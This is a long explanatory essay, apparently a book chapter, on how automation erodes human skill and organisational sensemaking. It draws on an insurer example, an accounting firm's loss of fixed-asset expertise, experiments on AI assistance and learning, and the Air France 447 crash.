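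Testing only the staff who used to make a decision can't show a firm whether it has lost the ability to interpret unusual cases. If claims handlers do worse on unusual files than they did five years ago, other people involved in the decision may now have that ability. The fairer test is to give an unusual file to everyone who now has a part in the decision, including the data scientists and the auditor, let them discuss it, and see whether anyone proposes a second interpretation. If no one does, and the claims handlers of five years ago would have, the organisation as a whole has lost the ability.

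A correct interpretation can also come too late. If a data scientist discovers in the spring that a burst main explains November's cluster, the bus driver has already spent the winter with a ruined kitchen. Someone in the old office might have worked it out within days. When an organisation can easily reverse a decision, the delay may be acceptable in return for a better view of the whole. A refused claim can be paid later, with interest, but backdated benefits can't make up for the meals a family missed during four months without them.

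It also matters who can act on a new interpretation. The sales organisation's old experts knew their customers but lost the authority to say what that knowledge meant. At the insurer, the first person to learn about the burst main will probably be whoever answers complaint calls. By the third call, she may well suspect that the whole street has been flooded from outside. If she can only choose a complaint code from a list and promise a reply within ten working days, she will have the right interpretation but no way to act on it or pass it on.

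## How do people lose the knowledge that interpretation depends on?

Suppose the insurer lets the woman who answers complaint calls pass her suspicion to a claims specialist, who can reopen every refused claim on the street. The specialist opens the bus driver's file and has to judge from three photographs and a plumber's invoice whether the water came from a pipe inside the house or from the road. Claims handlers used to learn how to make such judgments by working on ordinary claims, such as leaking dishwashers, but the system now settles those claims by itself.

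Skill erosion occurs when people lose, or never develop, knowledge of a task that a machine now performs. It matters for sensemaking because people recognise a detail as odd by comparing it with what they know to be usual. A specialist who has seen few flooded kitchens may see a tidemark on the outside of the back door and not think to ask about it.

### The practice that automation takes away

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described the problem in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who distrust human operators automate every task they can and leave the operators the rest, which in practice means watching the system and taking over when it fails.

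An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the output oscillate around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a novice again. He also takes over when something has already gone wrong and the job requires better than average skill. His clumsiness then makes the fault harder to interpret, because an odd response from the plant might come from the fault or from his last adjustment. The claims handler whose letter caused four people to withdraw was also interpreting a situation she had partly created.

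Bainbridge's points about knowledge apply more directly to offices. She notes that people easily recall what they use often, but struggle to recall a school subject they haven't thought about since passing the exam. People also come to understand how a process behaves only by applying what they know and seeing whether it works. Classroom teaching without practice leaves them with facts they can't put in context or recall. In 1983, former manual operators monitored many automated plants, and Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have.

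That would explain why a firm can automate and notice no loss for a decade. The insurer's team leader can draw on ten years of fraud investigation when she reads a file. Her successor, who joined after the firm installed the system, will have whatever she learned from watching it. If the firm also cuts junior posts, there may be fewer successors.

Some of the knowledge that operators need is only hours old. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone called in during an emergency has to act without that feel for the process. The claims specialist is in a similar position when she opens a refused claim without having read the others that arrived that week.

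Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. But a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies for unfamiliar problems. She finds it ironic that firms train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because those systems rarely fail and so give them little practice.

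Her paper supports its argument with studies of process operators, but it does not track anyone's skills over time. Some of the argument does not apply to an insurer, where the specialist can spend an afternoon on a file and does not need delicate timing. Testing the rest requires an office where a machine did the work for years and then stopped.

### Seven years of fixed-asset accounts

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues discovered the skill loss they describe in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023) by accident. They were interviewing staff about automation at a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees when several accountants mentioned struggling with a task they used to find easy.

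The task was accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, whose cost a company spreads over several years as depreciation. In the firm's country, depreciation on the same asset can differ between the accounts and the tax return. If a company depreciates a turbine by €10,000 in its accounts this year but only €8,000 in its tax return, the accountant has to record the €2,000 difference and carry it forward. If she forgets, and others forget in later years, the mismatch grows and becomes very hard to trace. The official guidance gives little practical help, so accountants learn mostly by doing the work.

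In 2008 the firm bought a program to take over this work. An accountant typed in what each asset had cost and how to depreciate it. The program calculated the figures for the accounts and for tax, kept track of the differences, and produced a report that looked just like the tax office's own form. It also printed answers to questions that the tax office was likely to ask. Its maker updated it whenever the law changed. "You didn't have to think about anything at all," said Sue, who had been at the firm for 15 years. Errors, which had been frequent, almost vanished.

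The firm took some precautions. The program could show the logic behind its figures, and the managers made one accountant its "key user", who took outside courses and then taught the others.

In 2015 managers withdrew the program, though it was working well, because they wanted the whole company on one standard accounting platform. The new platform had no function for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The key user disliked the decision and soon left, taking much of the remaining expertise.

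The others could no longer work out and report the depreciation in many cases. They also did not know that the program had been automatically allocating the differences between the two sets of figures, so no one was doing it now. "We kind of didn't even know," said Amy, another accountant. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the same case, adds that people planning the changeover had talked about leaving out some "luxury feature", which turned out to be this function. The accountants had sent in requests for the new system, but they could not ask for a function they did not know the old one had.

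People discovered the error when balance sheets stopped matching. In the 2023 account, the tax agency and clients began asking about mismatches some months after the change. In the 2018 account, the accountants noticed after the allocations had been missing for two years. The papers also differ on how long the firm had used the program (seven years in one, more than a decade in the other). The story rests largely on what people remembered, so these details are uncertain. Both accounts agree that a legally required step went undone for a long time without anyone responsible for it noticing.

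One client asked, "How can we trust your figures now?" Carol, who ran the unit and knew the task well, asked an accountant where some numbers in an old tax report had come from. The accountant told her they came from the program's report.

The firm had to call in consultants from the program's maker, who reconstructed the missing amounts in a spreadsheet and corrected the reports in time to avoid sanctions. The accountants opened old client files in an offline copy of the program and worked out its rules from its figures. They also read the tax law, asked colleagues in other departments, and wrote manuals. Managers ran workshops on example cases and made outside courses compulsory. Carol told team leaders to stop ruling on what was right and wrong, so that the teams would have to work things out before asking. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving, and the firm was trying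 to automate some of the repetitive steps again.

So the firm could reverse the loss, at least for this task, though the recovery depended on knowledge that others had kept. The program's maker still understood the rules, and the old files still held worked examples. Recovery would have been harder for a firm whose supplier had closed down.

### How reliance fed on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge calls "shifting the burden". A tired person can sleep more and exercise, which takes effort and works slowly, or drink coffee, which works at once but makes it easier to put off sleep and exercise. Similarly, the accountants could lighten a burdensome task by becoming good at it or by leaving it to the program.

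1. **Reliance.** The program does the work correctly, and the accountants have time for other things.
2. **Complacency.** This is the assumption that a usually reliable system is working, made without checking. Amy remembered having "no worries whatsoever".
3. **Weaker activity awareness.** The accountants stop following which steps the task involves. They hardly ever opened the function that explained the program's logic.
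4. **Weaker competence maintenance.** They stop keeping up with the subject. Amy often tuned out during internal training because the program already took the new rules into account.
5. **Weaker output assessment.** They stop checking results, and sent reports to the tax agency unexamined. When the agency asked questions, another accountant, Mary, pasted in the program's suggested replies.
6. **Skill erosion.** The task becomes harder to do by hand than it was at the start, so the program looks even more necessary.

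A similar cycle developed among the managers. The program made the unit more productive and caused no visible trouble, so they saw little reason to insist on training. They encouraged the accountants to attend courses but did not require it, and never tested the accountants' knowledge.

The three kinds of attention in the middle of the loop do not matter equally for interpretation. An accountant who has stopped checking results can start again if her manager tells her to, but one who has forgotten that a step exists can check every figure on the page and still not notice that one is missing. The missing allocation could not serve as a cue for her because she no longer had the frame in which its absence meant anything.

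The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the skill loss themselves, and nobody had measured their skill before the program arrived. The researchers built their model to fit this one firm, then showed it to other practitioners. Those practitioners recognised the problem, which is encouraging but isn't the same as testing the model at a second firm. The word "erosion" also covers both losing knowledge and never gaining it. Sue had once known the task well, but one accountant in the 2018 report had never done it without the program.

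Poor planning could also explain the missing step, since any firm that replaces a program without listing what it does can expect to lose some functions. But only someone who knows the task can write a complete list, so this explanation overlaps with the loss of knowledge.

The kind of software also matters. In *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022) class the program as an expert system, meaning it followed rules written by human experts. This helped the accountants recover, since they could work out the rules from its figures. An insurer that withdrew a model trained on a hundred thousand files would have no such rules to copy into a manual. But the accounting program was almost never wrong, so trusting it was reasonable while it was in use. A fraud model that makes regular, visible mistakes would give its users more reason to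 stay alert.

In their 2018 paper, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite other research on business software, with mixed results. Sayed found that a company-wide planning system did not deskill employees, while Orellana found that people lost knowledge of the task but gained knowledge of the system. That exchange may keep an office productive, but it would have helped the accountants little, because the system they had come to know had disappeared.

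### Taking the help away

Interviews at one firm can't show what the accountants would have known without the program. Bauer and colleagues made that kind of comparison in an investment game. They recruited 291 people in Britain to play 12 games of five decisions each. Before each decision, four fictional experts said whether they thought the market was high or low. The expert who was most reliable in a good economy was no better than chance in a bad one, and players had to work this out themselves from feedback after every decision.

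About half the players also saw predictions from a machine-learning model, which were right roughly 85% of the time. After six games, the predictions stopped without warning.

While they had the model's predictions, these players chose the better investment 71.7% of the time, against 60.2% for players who never had them. After losing the predictions, they chose it 61.9% of the time, against 65.1% for the others, who had been learning all along. Because players were randomly assigned to see the predictions, the 3.2-point difference is good evidence that having them slowed learning. But the effect was small and brief. The gap was nearly five points in the first game after the withdrawal and had almost closed by the last. When Bauer and colleagues tested the six games separately, the gap was statistically significant at the 5% level in only one. Over all 12 games, the players who had been given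 the model still did better.

An insurer could reasonably accept that trade-off for small claims. Bauer and colleagues point out that it looks worse where a mistake is serious or hard to reverse, as in medical diagnosis, because people catch up while handling real cases.

By chance, 12% of the assisted players, about 18 people, saw a wrong prediction on their first decision. They overruled the model more often from then on. After the model was withdrawn, they chose well 65.4% of the time, about the same as players who had never had help, compared with 61.4% for the other assisted players. This is only a hint that doubting the model early protects learning, because the group was small and the difference between the two assisted groups falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

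Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found larger effects with a chatbot. In their first experiment, 354 Americans worked on fractions, and just over half of them had a sidebar with GPT-5, which had been given the answers. After 12 problems the sidebar disappeared and everyone tried three more. People who had used AI solved 57% of these, against 74% in the control group. The difference between the group averages was 0.45 standard deviations (Cohen's d), where a standard deviation measures how much individuals vary.

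Part of that gap came from how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed 43 people from the control group but only 6 from the AI group, where weak solvers could pass using the chatbot's answers. In a second experiment, with 667 recruits, they screened everyone beforehand without AI, and the difference shrank to 71% against 77% (Cohen's d = 0.20). A third experiment, on reading comprehension, had 201 recruits and produced scores of 76% and 89% (d = 0.42).

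Participants could also skip a problem without penalty. Those who had lost their AI skipped more often in the first and third experiments, while in the second the difference was too small to count as reliable. Skipping is more relevant to sensemaking than wrong answers are, because making sense of an unclear situation requires people to stay confused for a while. A specialist who expects every file to make sense within a minute will tend to settle on "fraud ring" because it is already on the screen. However, Liu and colleagues paid participants a flat fee regardless of their answers, and people doing a job they care about may be more patient.

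The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so we can learn little from them about effects over a career. Budzyń and colleagues studied conditions closer to working life in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), an observational study at several centres published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a video image to search the bowel for growths, and AI can mark suspicious spots as the camera moves. The fear is that doctors who get used to the marks will search less well without them.

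The study of doctors matters because the question is whether professionals lose a skill they already have, whereas Bauer's players and most users in the chatbot experiments were still learning or practising. But Liu and colleagues count the study as correlational evidence. Without random assignment, doctors might seem to lose skill after AI arrives because they are seeing different patients or working through longer lists, or because the examinations done without AI are no longer typical. The study is a reason to run a randomised trial with working specialists.

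### Learning with the answer at hand

Programmers have to learn new tools throughout their careers, so studying them is a useful way to test Bainbridge's worry about later generations. In a trial for the AI company Anthropic, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had a chatbot that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

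The programmers with AI scored about four points lower on a 27-point quiz than those without it (Cohen's d = 0.74). They did not finish significantly faster, partly because some spent as long as 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot. In an early pilot, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers later checked screen recordings.

Scores seemed to depend a great deal on how people used the chatbot. Four people who only pasted in its code were the fastest group, averaging under 20 minutes, and scored 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two who let the chatbot write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and their members chose how to work, so the better scorers may simply have been keener to learn.

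Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews the wider evidence, which includes null and opposite results. Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant improved later scores. A trial of essay writing found better essays but no difference in what the writers learned. The term "metacognitive laziness", meaning reduced self-monitoring, comes from that trial. Bastani and colleagues compared two versions of a mathematics tutor, Barcaui tested students' memory weeks after they had studied with a chatbot, and Kumar and colleagues had AI coach people in responding with empathy.

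| Trial | People | Help from AI | Later performance without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, 2025 | About 1,000 school pupils, across all groups | Tutor that gave answers | 17% lower than with no AI |
| Bastani and colleagues, 2025 | The same trial | Tutor that gave hints | No detectable difference |
| Barcaui, 2025 | 120 | Unrestricted chatbot | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
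| Essay-writing trial, 2025 | 117 | ChatGPT | No detectable difference in knowledge or its transfer |
| Contractor and Reyes, 2026 | 211 | General assistant | 0.27 standard deviations higher, mostly lasting a week |
| Kumar and colleagues, 2026 | 968 | Feedback on people's own attempts | 0.98 standard deviations better on most measures |

These results rule out the claim that working with AI always makes people less able. Fan thinks the outcome may depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking, and the trials fit that idea fairly well. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, people who asked the assistant for explanations gained most, while those who had it write their text lost their gains when they could no longer use it. But no trial has randomly assigned people to think or not to think. Researchers can choose whether a tutor offers hints, and pupils can still click through them without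 reading.

Larger studies have the same problem. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use in practice were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had reached the rosters of two elite contests. The best programmers may use AI in ways that demand more of them, or they may learn well whatever tools they use. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. People who find puzzles hard are also more likely to ask for help, which may explain some of the difference.

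Judging by the trials, the design of the job matters more for the insurer than whether it uses a model. A trainee who receives finished decisions is like the pupils whose tutor gave them answers. If she writes down her own view of a claim and the system then criticises it, she is closer to the people Kumar and colleagues coached. All the participants in these trials at least saw the problems, so none of the trials tested the harsher arrangement in which a system settles claims overnight without her.

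### Doing the task, catching an error, changing the question

The specialist with the bus driver's file may need three abilities. She needs the task skill to assess a flooded kitchen herself. She also has to recognise that a refusal with a score of 0.83 is wrong. And she may have to reframe the problem by realising that whether this man is lying is a poor question when every home on the street has flooded.

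Nearly all the experiments measure task skill. They support the fairly firm conclusion that learners who are given answers are often worse at the task once that help stops, at least for a while. The evidence for experienced people is much weaker and consists mainly of the accountants' memories and the observational study of colonoscopy.

Fewer studies have looked at whether people can spot a wrong output. In Bauer and colleagues' game, players overruled the model less often over the first six games, including when its predictions were wrong. This improved their results, because the model was right 85% of the time, so it is weak evidence that they were losing the ability to spot errors. Shen and Tamkin's quiz gives better evidence. The gap between the groups was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill the programmers without AI had practised by encountering and fixing more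 errors while working. This finding was exploratory, though, and came from part of one quiz with 52 people.

Skill at a task doesn't reliably indicate this second ability. Many people can tell that a piano is out of tune without being able to tune it. Bainbridge also saw that if a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, even a skilled person can't retrace its decisions and can judge only whether they look acceptable. The specialist would have to judge whether forty refusals in one postcode look acceptable, which is close to asking what is going on there.

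None of these experiments tests reframing. Fractions, reading questions and a Python quiz all have an agreed question and a correct answer, so a person who struggles with them faces uncertainty rather than ambiguity. The investment game comes closest, because players had to interpret the same expert's opinion differently in a good economy and a bad one. But the game contained only those two frames, and players saw the market's true state after every decision, so more data would eventually resolve the uncertainty. At the accounting firm, people did fail to see that there was a question to ask, but tax law provided the answer once somebody looked.

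The argument that sensemaking is being lost therefore also assumes that people need knowledge of a task to reframe it. Wagner Dodge's escape fire at Mann Gulch supports this, since he could not have invented it without knowing what a fire needs to burn. The evidence at the insurer would be mixed. The team leader's experience led her to suspect fraud, while the first person to suspect a burst main was a call handler who may never have assessed a claim. But the call handler's suspicion did not help the bus driver until it reached someone who could tell from three photographs which way the water had come in.

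## Why can the loss stay hidden until something unusual happens?

The insurer's managers would probably not notice that their claims specialist knows too little about flooded kitchens. The system settles most of the month's claims correctly, and the few files that need her knowledge hardly change the averages managers see. The accountants who no longer understood fixed assets also produced nearly faultless reports while their program ran.

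Safety researchers have examined this problem most closely in aviation, where ordinary flights go extremely well and recorders preserve what happened on the others.

### The paradox of almost totally safe systems

René Amalberti, a French safety researcher, observed in 2001 that very safe industries such as airlines and nuclear power seem to stop getting safer at about five disasters per ten million units of activity. Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik (2017), in *Cognition, Technology, and Organizational Limits*, build on his explanation, the paradox of almost totally safe systems.

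A dangerous process is safe only within certain limits. An airliner at a given height, for example, must fly neither too slowly nor too fast. Designers add rules, checks and automatic protections to keep operators well inside those limits, and these work so well that an operator may go years without coming near one. She then has no chance to learn how to recognise that a limit is close or how well she would cope, and uneventful shifts give her no reason to wonder. When a rare combination of events defeats the protections, she has to deal with a limit for the first time in an emergency.

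The protections also hide the loss they cause, because they prevent the small mistakes that would have revealed it. An organisation that responds to a disaster by adding more protections may make matters worse, since its operators will have even less experience near the limits of safe operation.

Oliver and colleagues restate the paradox in terms of organisational limits, a concept Moshe Farjoun and William Starbuck developed from the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Every organisation's current capabilities limit the range, amount, duration and quality of what it can do. Before the accident, NASA was trying to meet 211 performance targets and a public deadline while flying what was really an experimental vehicle.

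Some limits are endogenous and come from people's own skills, knowledge and experience. Others are exogenous and come from outside, such as the laws of physics, a regulation, or a machine that stops its user from doing something. Cockpit automation is an exogenous limit that keeps the aircraft out of danger, but over time it may also reduce what the pilot can handle unaided.

Tightening limits from outside may shrink people's own abilities. Researchers could test this by comparing pilots who often fly by hand with those who rarely do. This claim is more useful than saying that organisations fail when they exceed their limits, which is close to a truism because people often discover a limit only by exceeding it.

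### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people aboard, and crashed into the Atlantic less than four hours later. Searchers took almost two years to find the wreckage, 3,900 metres down. The recorders they recovered are the main evidence for the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigators.

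Three pilots shared the flight so that each could rest. The captain, Marc Dubois, had nearly 11,000 flying hours, David Robert had about 6,500 and Pierre-Cédric Bonin had just under 3,000. Their route crossed a belt of tropical storms. Bonin was uneasy about the storms and several times suggested climbing, but the air was too warm for the heavy aircraft to climb much. Dubois left to rest at about two in the morning without giving instructions for the storms. Bonin was flying and, by implication, in charge, with the more experienced Robert beside him.

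At 2:10:05, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed. The computers detected that the speed readings disagreed and, as designed, disconnected the autopilot and withdrew the protection that normally makes a stall almost impossible. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose.

The aircraft was not yet in danger. The BEA found in a simulation that the aircraft's pitch and height would have changed little if Bonin had left the controls alone. Instead he overcorrected a slight roll, and the aircraft rocked from side to side for half a minute. He also raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. Robert correctly said "we've lost the speeds". The airline had a procedure for lost speed readings, but neither pilot called for it.

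Robert told Bonin to descend. Bonin agreed and eased the nose down, though not enough to stop the climb. Robert could not easily see what Bonin was doing, because each pilot on an Airbus has a small stick on his own side of the cockpit. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. Bonin added power and pulled the nose up again. The aircraft reached almost 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall.

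When Dubois returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up. None of the three recognised the stall. At about 9,000 feet Bonin said, "But I've been at maxi nose-up for a while", and Dubois at once told him not to climb. By then the aircraft was too low to recover. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone aboard died.

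### Cues that the crew could not fit together

The pilots had many signs of a stall. None of the pilots survived, so BEA and Oliver and colleagues inferred the reasons in the last column from the recordings, the design of the aircraft and the pilots' training.

| Cue | What it meant | Why the crew may have read it differently |
|---|---|---|
| A synthetic voice called "stall" 75 times | The wing was at too steep an angle | The first bursts were brief and could pass for false alarms, and with its normal protections the aircraft could hardly stall |
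| The aircraft shook | A stall was beginning | Some training material linked shaking to flying too fast as well |
| The speed readings recovered within about a minute | They were correct again | The aircraft had lost so much speed that they looked wrong |
| Guide bars on the display mostly called for a climb | They were following an automatic setting that ignored the stall | Pilots rely on these bars for most of a normal flight |
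| A screen listed the systems that had switched off | The computers had rejected the speed readings | No message said that the speed readings disagreed |

The stall warning became misleading. Its designers had made it switch off when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, to prevent false alarms, and it did so repeatedly during the deep stall. When Bonin lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik, in *The limits of almost totally safe systems*, describe this as "the wrong cue in response to the right action". Bonin's own actions were partly producing the signs he was interpreting, and on at least two occasions he appears to have responded to the warning by pulling up, which silenced it.

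He may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast. He said he had the impression that they had speed, and he reduced the power and tried to extend the speed brakes. Excess speed would have explained the noise and shaking, and raising the nose is a sensible way to slow down. Robert seems to have had no explanation. He told the captain that they had tried everything and did not understand anything.

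### Which failures were of skill?

Bonin's rough handling in the first minute was a failure of skill, as neither he nor Robert had practised flying by hand at high altitude, where small stick movements have large effects. The crew's failure to recognise the stall was a failure of sensemaking, because they had the relevant cues but no frame that connected them.

The crew did not use the procedure for lost speed readings. Both copilots had practised for this failure in a simulator some months earlier, but that exercise did not include the flood of messages they now faced. A procedure helps only people who have recognised which situation they are in. BEA criticises a safety model that always expects a crew to steady the aircraft, diagnose the fault and find the right entry in a "dictionary of procedures".

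Other flights help separate the two kinds of failure. BEA examined 13 earlier cases in which Airbus crews lost reliable speed readings. It found no sign that any crew had applied the procedure, and four crews had not correctly identified the problem. But the crews handled the aircraft with restraint, and all 13 stayed within safe limits until the readings returned.

In November 2003, by contrast, pilots for the Brazilian airline TAM handled their aircraft about as roughly as Bonin did. They pulled the nose up and set off the stall warning. They then pushed the nose down hard in response, and their height varied by less than 600 feet. So crews survived a poor diagnosis when they flew gently, and one crew survived rough flying when it acted on the warning. On flight 447, both the handling and the response to the warning went wrong. These are only a few cases, and BEA had no account from the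 TAM pilots of what they were thinking.

Past training did not guarantee that a pilot would recognise a stall either. Dubois had done a stall exercise at 33,000 feet when he qualified on an older Airbus in 1990. But that was nineteen years earlier, long enough to forget the lesson, and he returned to the cockpit without having seen the climb that caused the stall.

It is harder to say how much automation contributed. No one had measured these pilots' skills over the years, and Bonin may never have acquired the ones he lacked, because he had trained for the airline on aircraft with similar protections. BEA also blames surprise, poor communication and confusing displays. It recommended that regulators consider requiring an instrument that shows the angle at which the wing meets the air. Such an instrument might have revealed the stall to a crew with the same training. The accident therefore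 illustrates well how the paradox can work, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

### Incidents that looked like successes

Air France captains had reported nine incidents between May 2008 and March 2009 in which ice disrupted the probes' speed readings on this type of aircraft and a closely related one. The airline discussed the problem for months with Airbus and the maker of the probes. It decided to fit a more resistant model, and the first batch arrived six days before the accident.

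Everyone involved had treated the incidents mainly as an equipment fault. In the meantime they relied on pilots to follow the procedure, and because the flights ended safely, they saw no reason to doubt that pilots would. Nobody realised that crews were repeatedly not using the procedure. The reports contained cues about how pilots behaved when automation failed, but people read them as reports about ice.

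Routine inspections were unlikely to reveal the weakness. Inspectors carried out about 80 checks a year across Air France's 350,000 flights, and crews generally behaved as they knew the inspectors expected. However, an internal Air France review of several events and accidents found that some long-haul and newly trained pilots flew poorly, and that crews had trouble understanding what was happening when systems failed. So the loss may not show up in an organisation's regular measures even when some people inside it know about it.

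### A gain on most flights and a loss on a few

Oliver and colleagues still credit cockpit automation with contributing "hugely" to the safety of modern flying, because it spares pilots a great deal of work and prevents many dangerous manoeuvres. The problems described here don't make it a mistake, since Flight 447 was one flight among many millions and a fair comparison has to include the accidents that automation prevented.

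Loss-of-control accidents, in which a crew can no longer keep an aircraft on its intended path, have been the exception to the general improvement. The airlines' trade association, IATA, counted 37 fatal ones between 2010 and 2014, with 1,242 deaths, or 43% of all deaths in the accidents it studied. That share is high partly because accidents from other causes have declined. Mohrmann (2026), in *Why we need more showers in the aircraft*, says the industry is very safe but has struggled for two decades to reduce the accident rate further. This is consistent with Amalberti's plateau, but it does not show that lost skill is the cause.

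The trade-off can be written down. Let q be the share of cases that are unusual, g the average gain from automating an ordinary case, and l the average extra loss when people who are out of practice mishandle an unusual one. Automation is worthwhile on average if (1 − q) × g is greater than q × l, which rearranges to

q < g / (g + l).

Suppose the insurer saves £20 on each ordinary claim and loses an extra £10,000 on each unusual one. Automation then saves money overall as long as fewer than about one claim in 500 is unusual. The insurer can work out the saving, g, from its budget. But it can estimate the share of unusual claims, q, and the extra loss on each, l, only from claims that someone has recognised as unusual, and the people who would recognise them are losing practice. The insurer is therefore likely to calculate that automation saves money even when it doesn't.

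An organisation can also try to reduce the loss while keeping most of the gain from automation. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that continuous use of automatic flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft, and told airlines to make sure pilots had opportunities to fly by hand when their workload was low. Flying by hand gives pilots practice at handling the aircraft, but not at responding to surprises. Simulators help only up to a point, because engineers have little data on how airliners behave in extreme positions and pilots in training sessions expect something to go wrong.

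### Five habits and what automation does to them

Studies of organisations that run dangerous operations with very few accidents suggest what else might help. Weick and his colleague Kathleen Sutcliffe describe mindful organising as five habits. *Safe limits, mindful organizing and loss of control in commercial aviation* (2019) argues that systems designed to be very safe may subtly undermine these habits. It draws on several theories and what is known about accidents, and the effects below are reasons to expect the habits to decline rather than measurements of a decline.

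**Preoccupation with failure** means treating a small failure as a possible sign of a larger one. Automation often corrects small failures before anyone sees them. On flight 447, the autopilot countered turbulence for about 15 seconds before it disconnected, which Bonin would otherwise have had to do himself. At the insurer, if a wrongly refused claimant never complains, the staff see no failure to think about. Automation can also reveal failures, since data recorders pick up incidents that crews describe vaguely or don't report.

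**Reluctance to simplify** means keeping more than one interpretation open as long as the evidence allows. A fraud score of 0.83 makes this harder because it already reduces the file to one question. Mohrmann thinks pilots trained mainly to follow procedures face a similar difficulty. He proposes that crews start by assuming they do not understand a situation, and switch to a set procedure once the situation proves simple. He reports only tentative signs that mindfulness training helps pilots deal with ambiguity.

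**Sensitivity to operations** is a current, first-hand sense of how the work is going. Long-haul pilots spend very little time flying by hand, and the claims specialist looks at a street only after the system has refused claims from several of its residents.

**Commitment to resilience** means building the ability to recover from surprises nobody planned for. People develop this ability by improvising, which reliable automation seldom requires. An insurer whose system has never failed may have no one who remembers how to settle a week's claims without it.

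**Deference to expertise** means decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. This partly happened on flight 447, when Robert informally took the lead after the autopilot disconnected and correctly gave the instruction to descend. But he couldn't see Bonin's stick, so he didn't know Bonin was still pulling back. In an office, staff may defer to the score instead of to the person answering complaint calls.

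### Does the lesson transfer to an office?

Office workers have much more time to respond than pilots do. Bonin and Robert had less than a minute before the aircraft left its safe limits, and their surprise made it harder to think. Losing skills through disuse matters less for the claims specialist, who has time to look things up or ask a colleague.

Offices can usually survive their mistakes, too. Oliver and colleagues suggest that people's abilities may decline less in settings that are not critical to safety, because there is less pressure to design out every error and staff can still learn by trial and error. But staff can only learn this way from errors they see. When a system settles claims overnight, it may keep making mistakes that nobody at the insurer sees or learns from.

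Organisations such as banks also face less rigid limits than aircraft do. An aircraft that flies too slowly for its height will fall, whereas a bank that breaches a regulator's capital rule may receive a concession or a rescue. Oliver and colleagues accept that this restricts how far their findings apply elsewhere. They still suggest that executives who see their organisation only through established routines are on a kind of autopilot. One air accident can't establish that, and they call for case studies in other settings.

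The cases differ most in what happens afterwards. The crash of flight 447 led to a search of the ocean floor, a three-year investigation and 41 safety recommendations. Investigators could compare the crew's words with the movements of the controls second by second. Forty wrongful refusals after a burst water main leave no wreckage to investigate. Each household knows only about its own letter, and some will pay for the repairs themselves because they don't expect to win an argument with an insurer. The accounting firm had a tax agency to question its figures, but no outside body keeps its own record of which households told the truth about a flooded kitchen.

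In an office, the loss may stay hidden even after something unusual happens. If none of the forty households complains, the insurer will probably record their claims as fraud prevented. Its November losses will look lower than usual, and its managers may take this as evidence that the system is working.

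## How does an organisation's learning change, and why might a firm accept that?

Suppose the insurer's managers like their November figures so much that they hand storm claims to the system as well and stop recruiting trainee handlers. Researchers would call this organisational learning, because past experience has changed the firm's routines. But the managers have drawn the wrong lesson, and the new routines leave the firm with fewer people who could notice the mistake.

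Routines had a similar weakness long before computers. Levitt and March (1988) point out that a routine passes on the lessons of past events without the history behind them. A new handler can follow the rule "ask for a plumber's invoice when claims cluster" without having heard of the fraud ring that prompted it. This spares her years of learning by experience. But when claims cluster for another reason, it would help her to know why the rule was written, and she may have to ask a colleague who was there.

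### Fewer routines, and less knowledge behind them

In *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022) expect that when a firm replaces people's decisions with a model's, its routines will become less varied and its staff will know less about the routines that remain.

In the old claims office, the former fraud investigator asked for invoices, the colleague from the phone lines rang the neighbours, and somebody else may have looked up the weather. Each habit was a small experiment, and the office could compare the results, which it can't do when a single model assesses every claim.

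The knowledge at risk is causal, contextual and general. A handler with causal knowledge understands why asking for an invoice deters fraudsters. With contextual knowledge, she also understands that a missing invoice means little in a week when every plumber in town is busy. Her general knowledge of how water moves through a house helps her assess claims that no rule covers.

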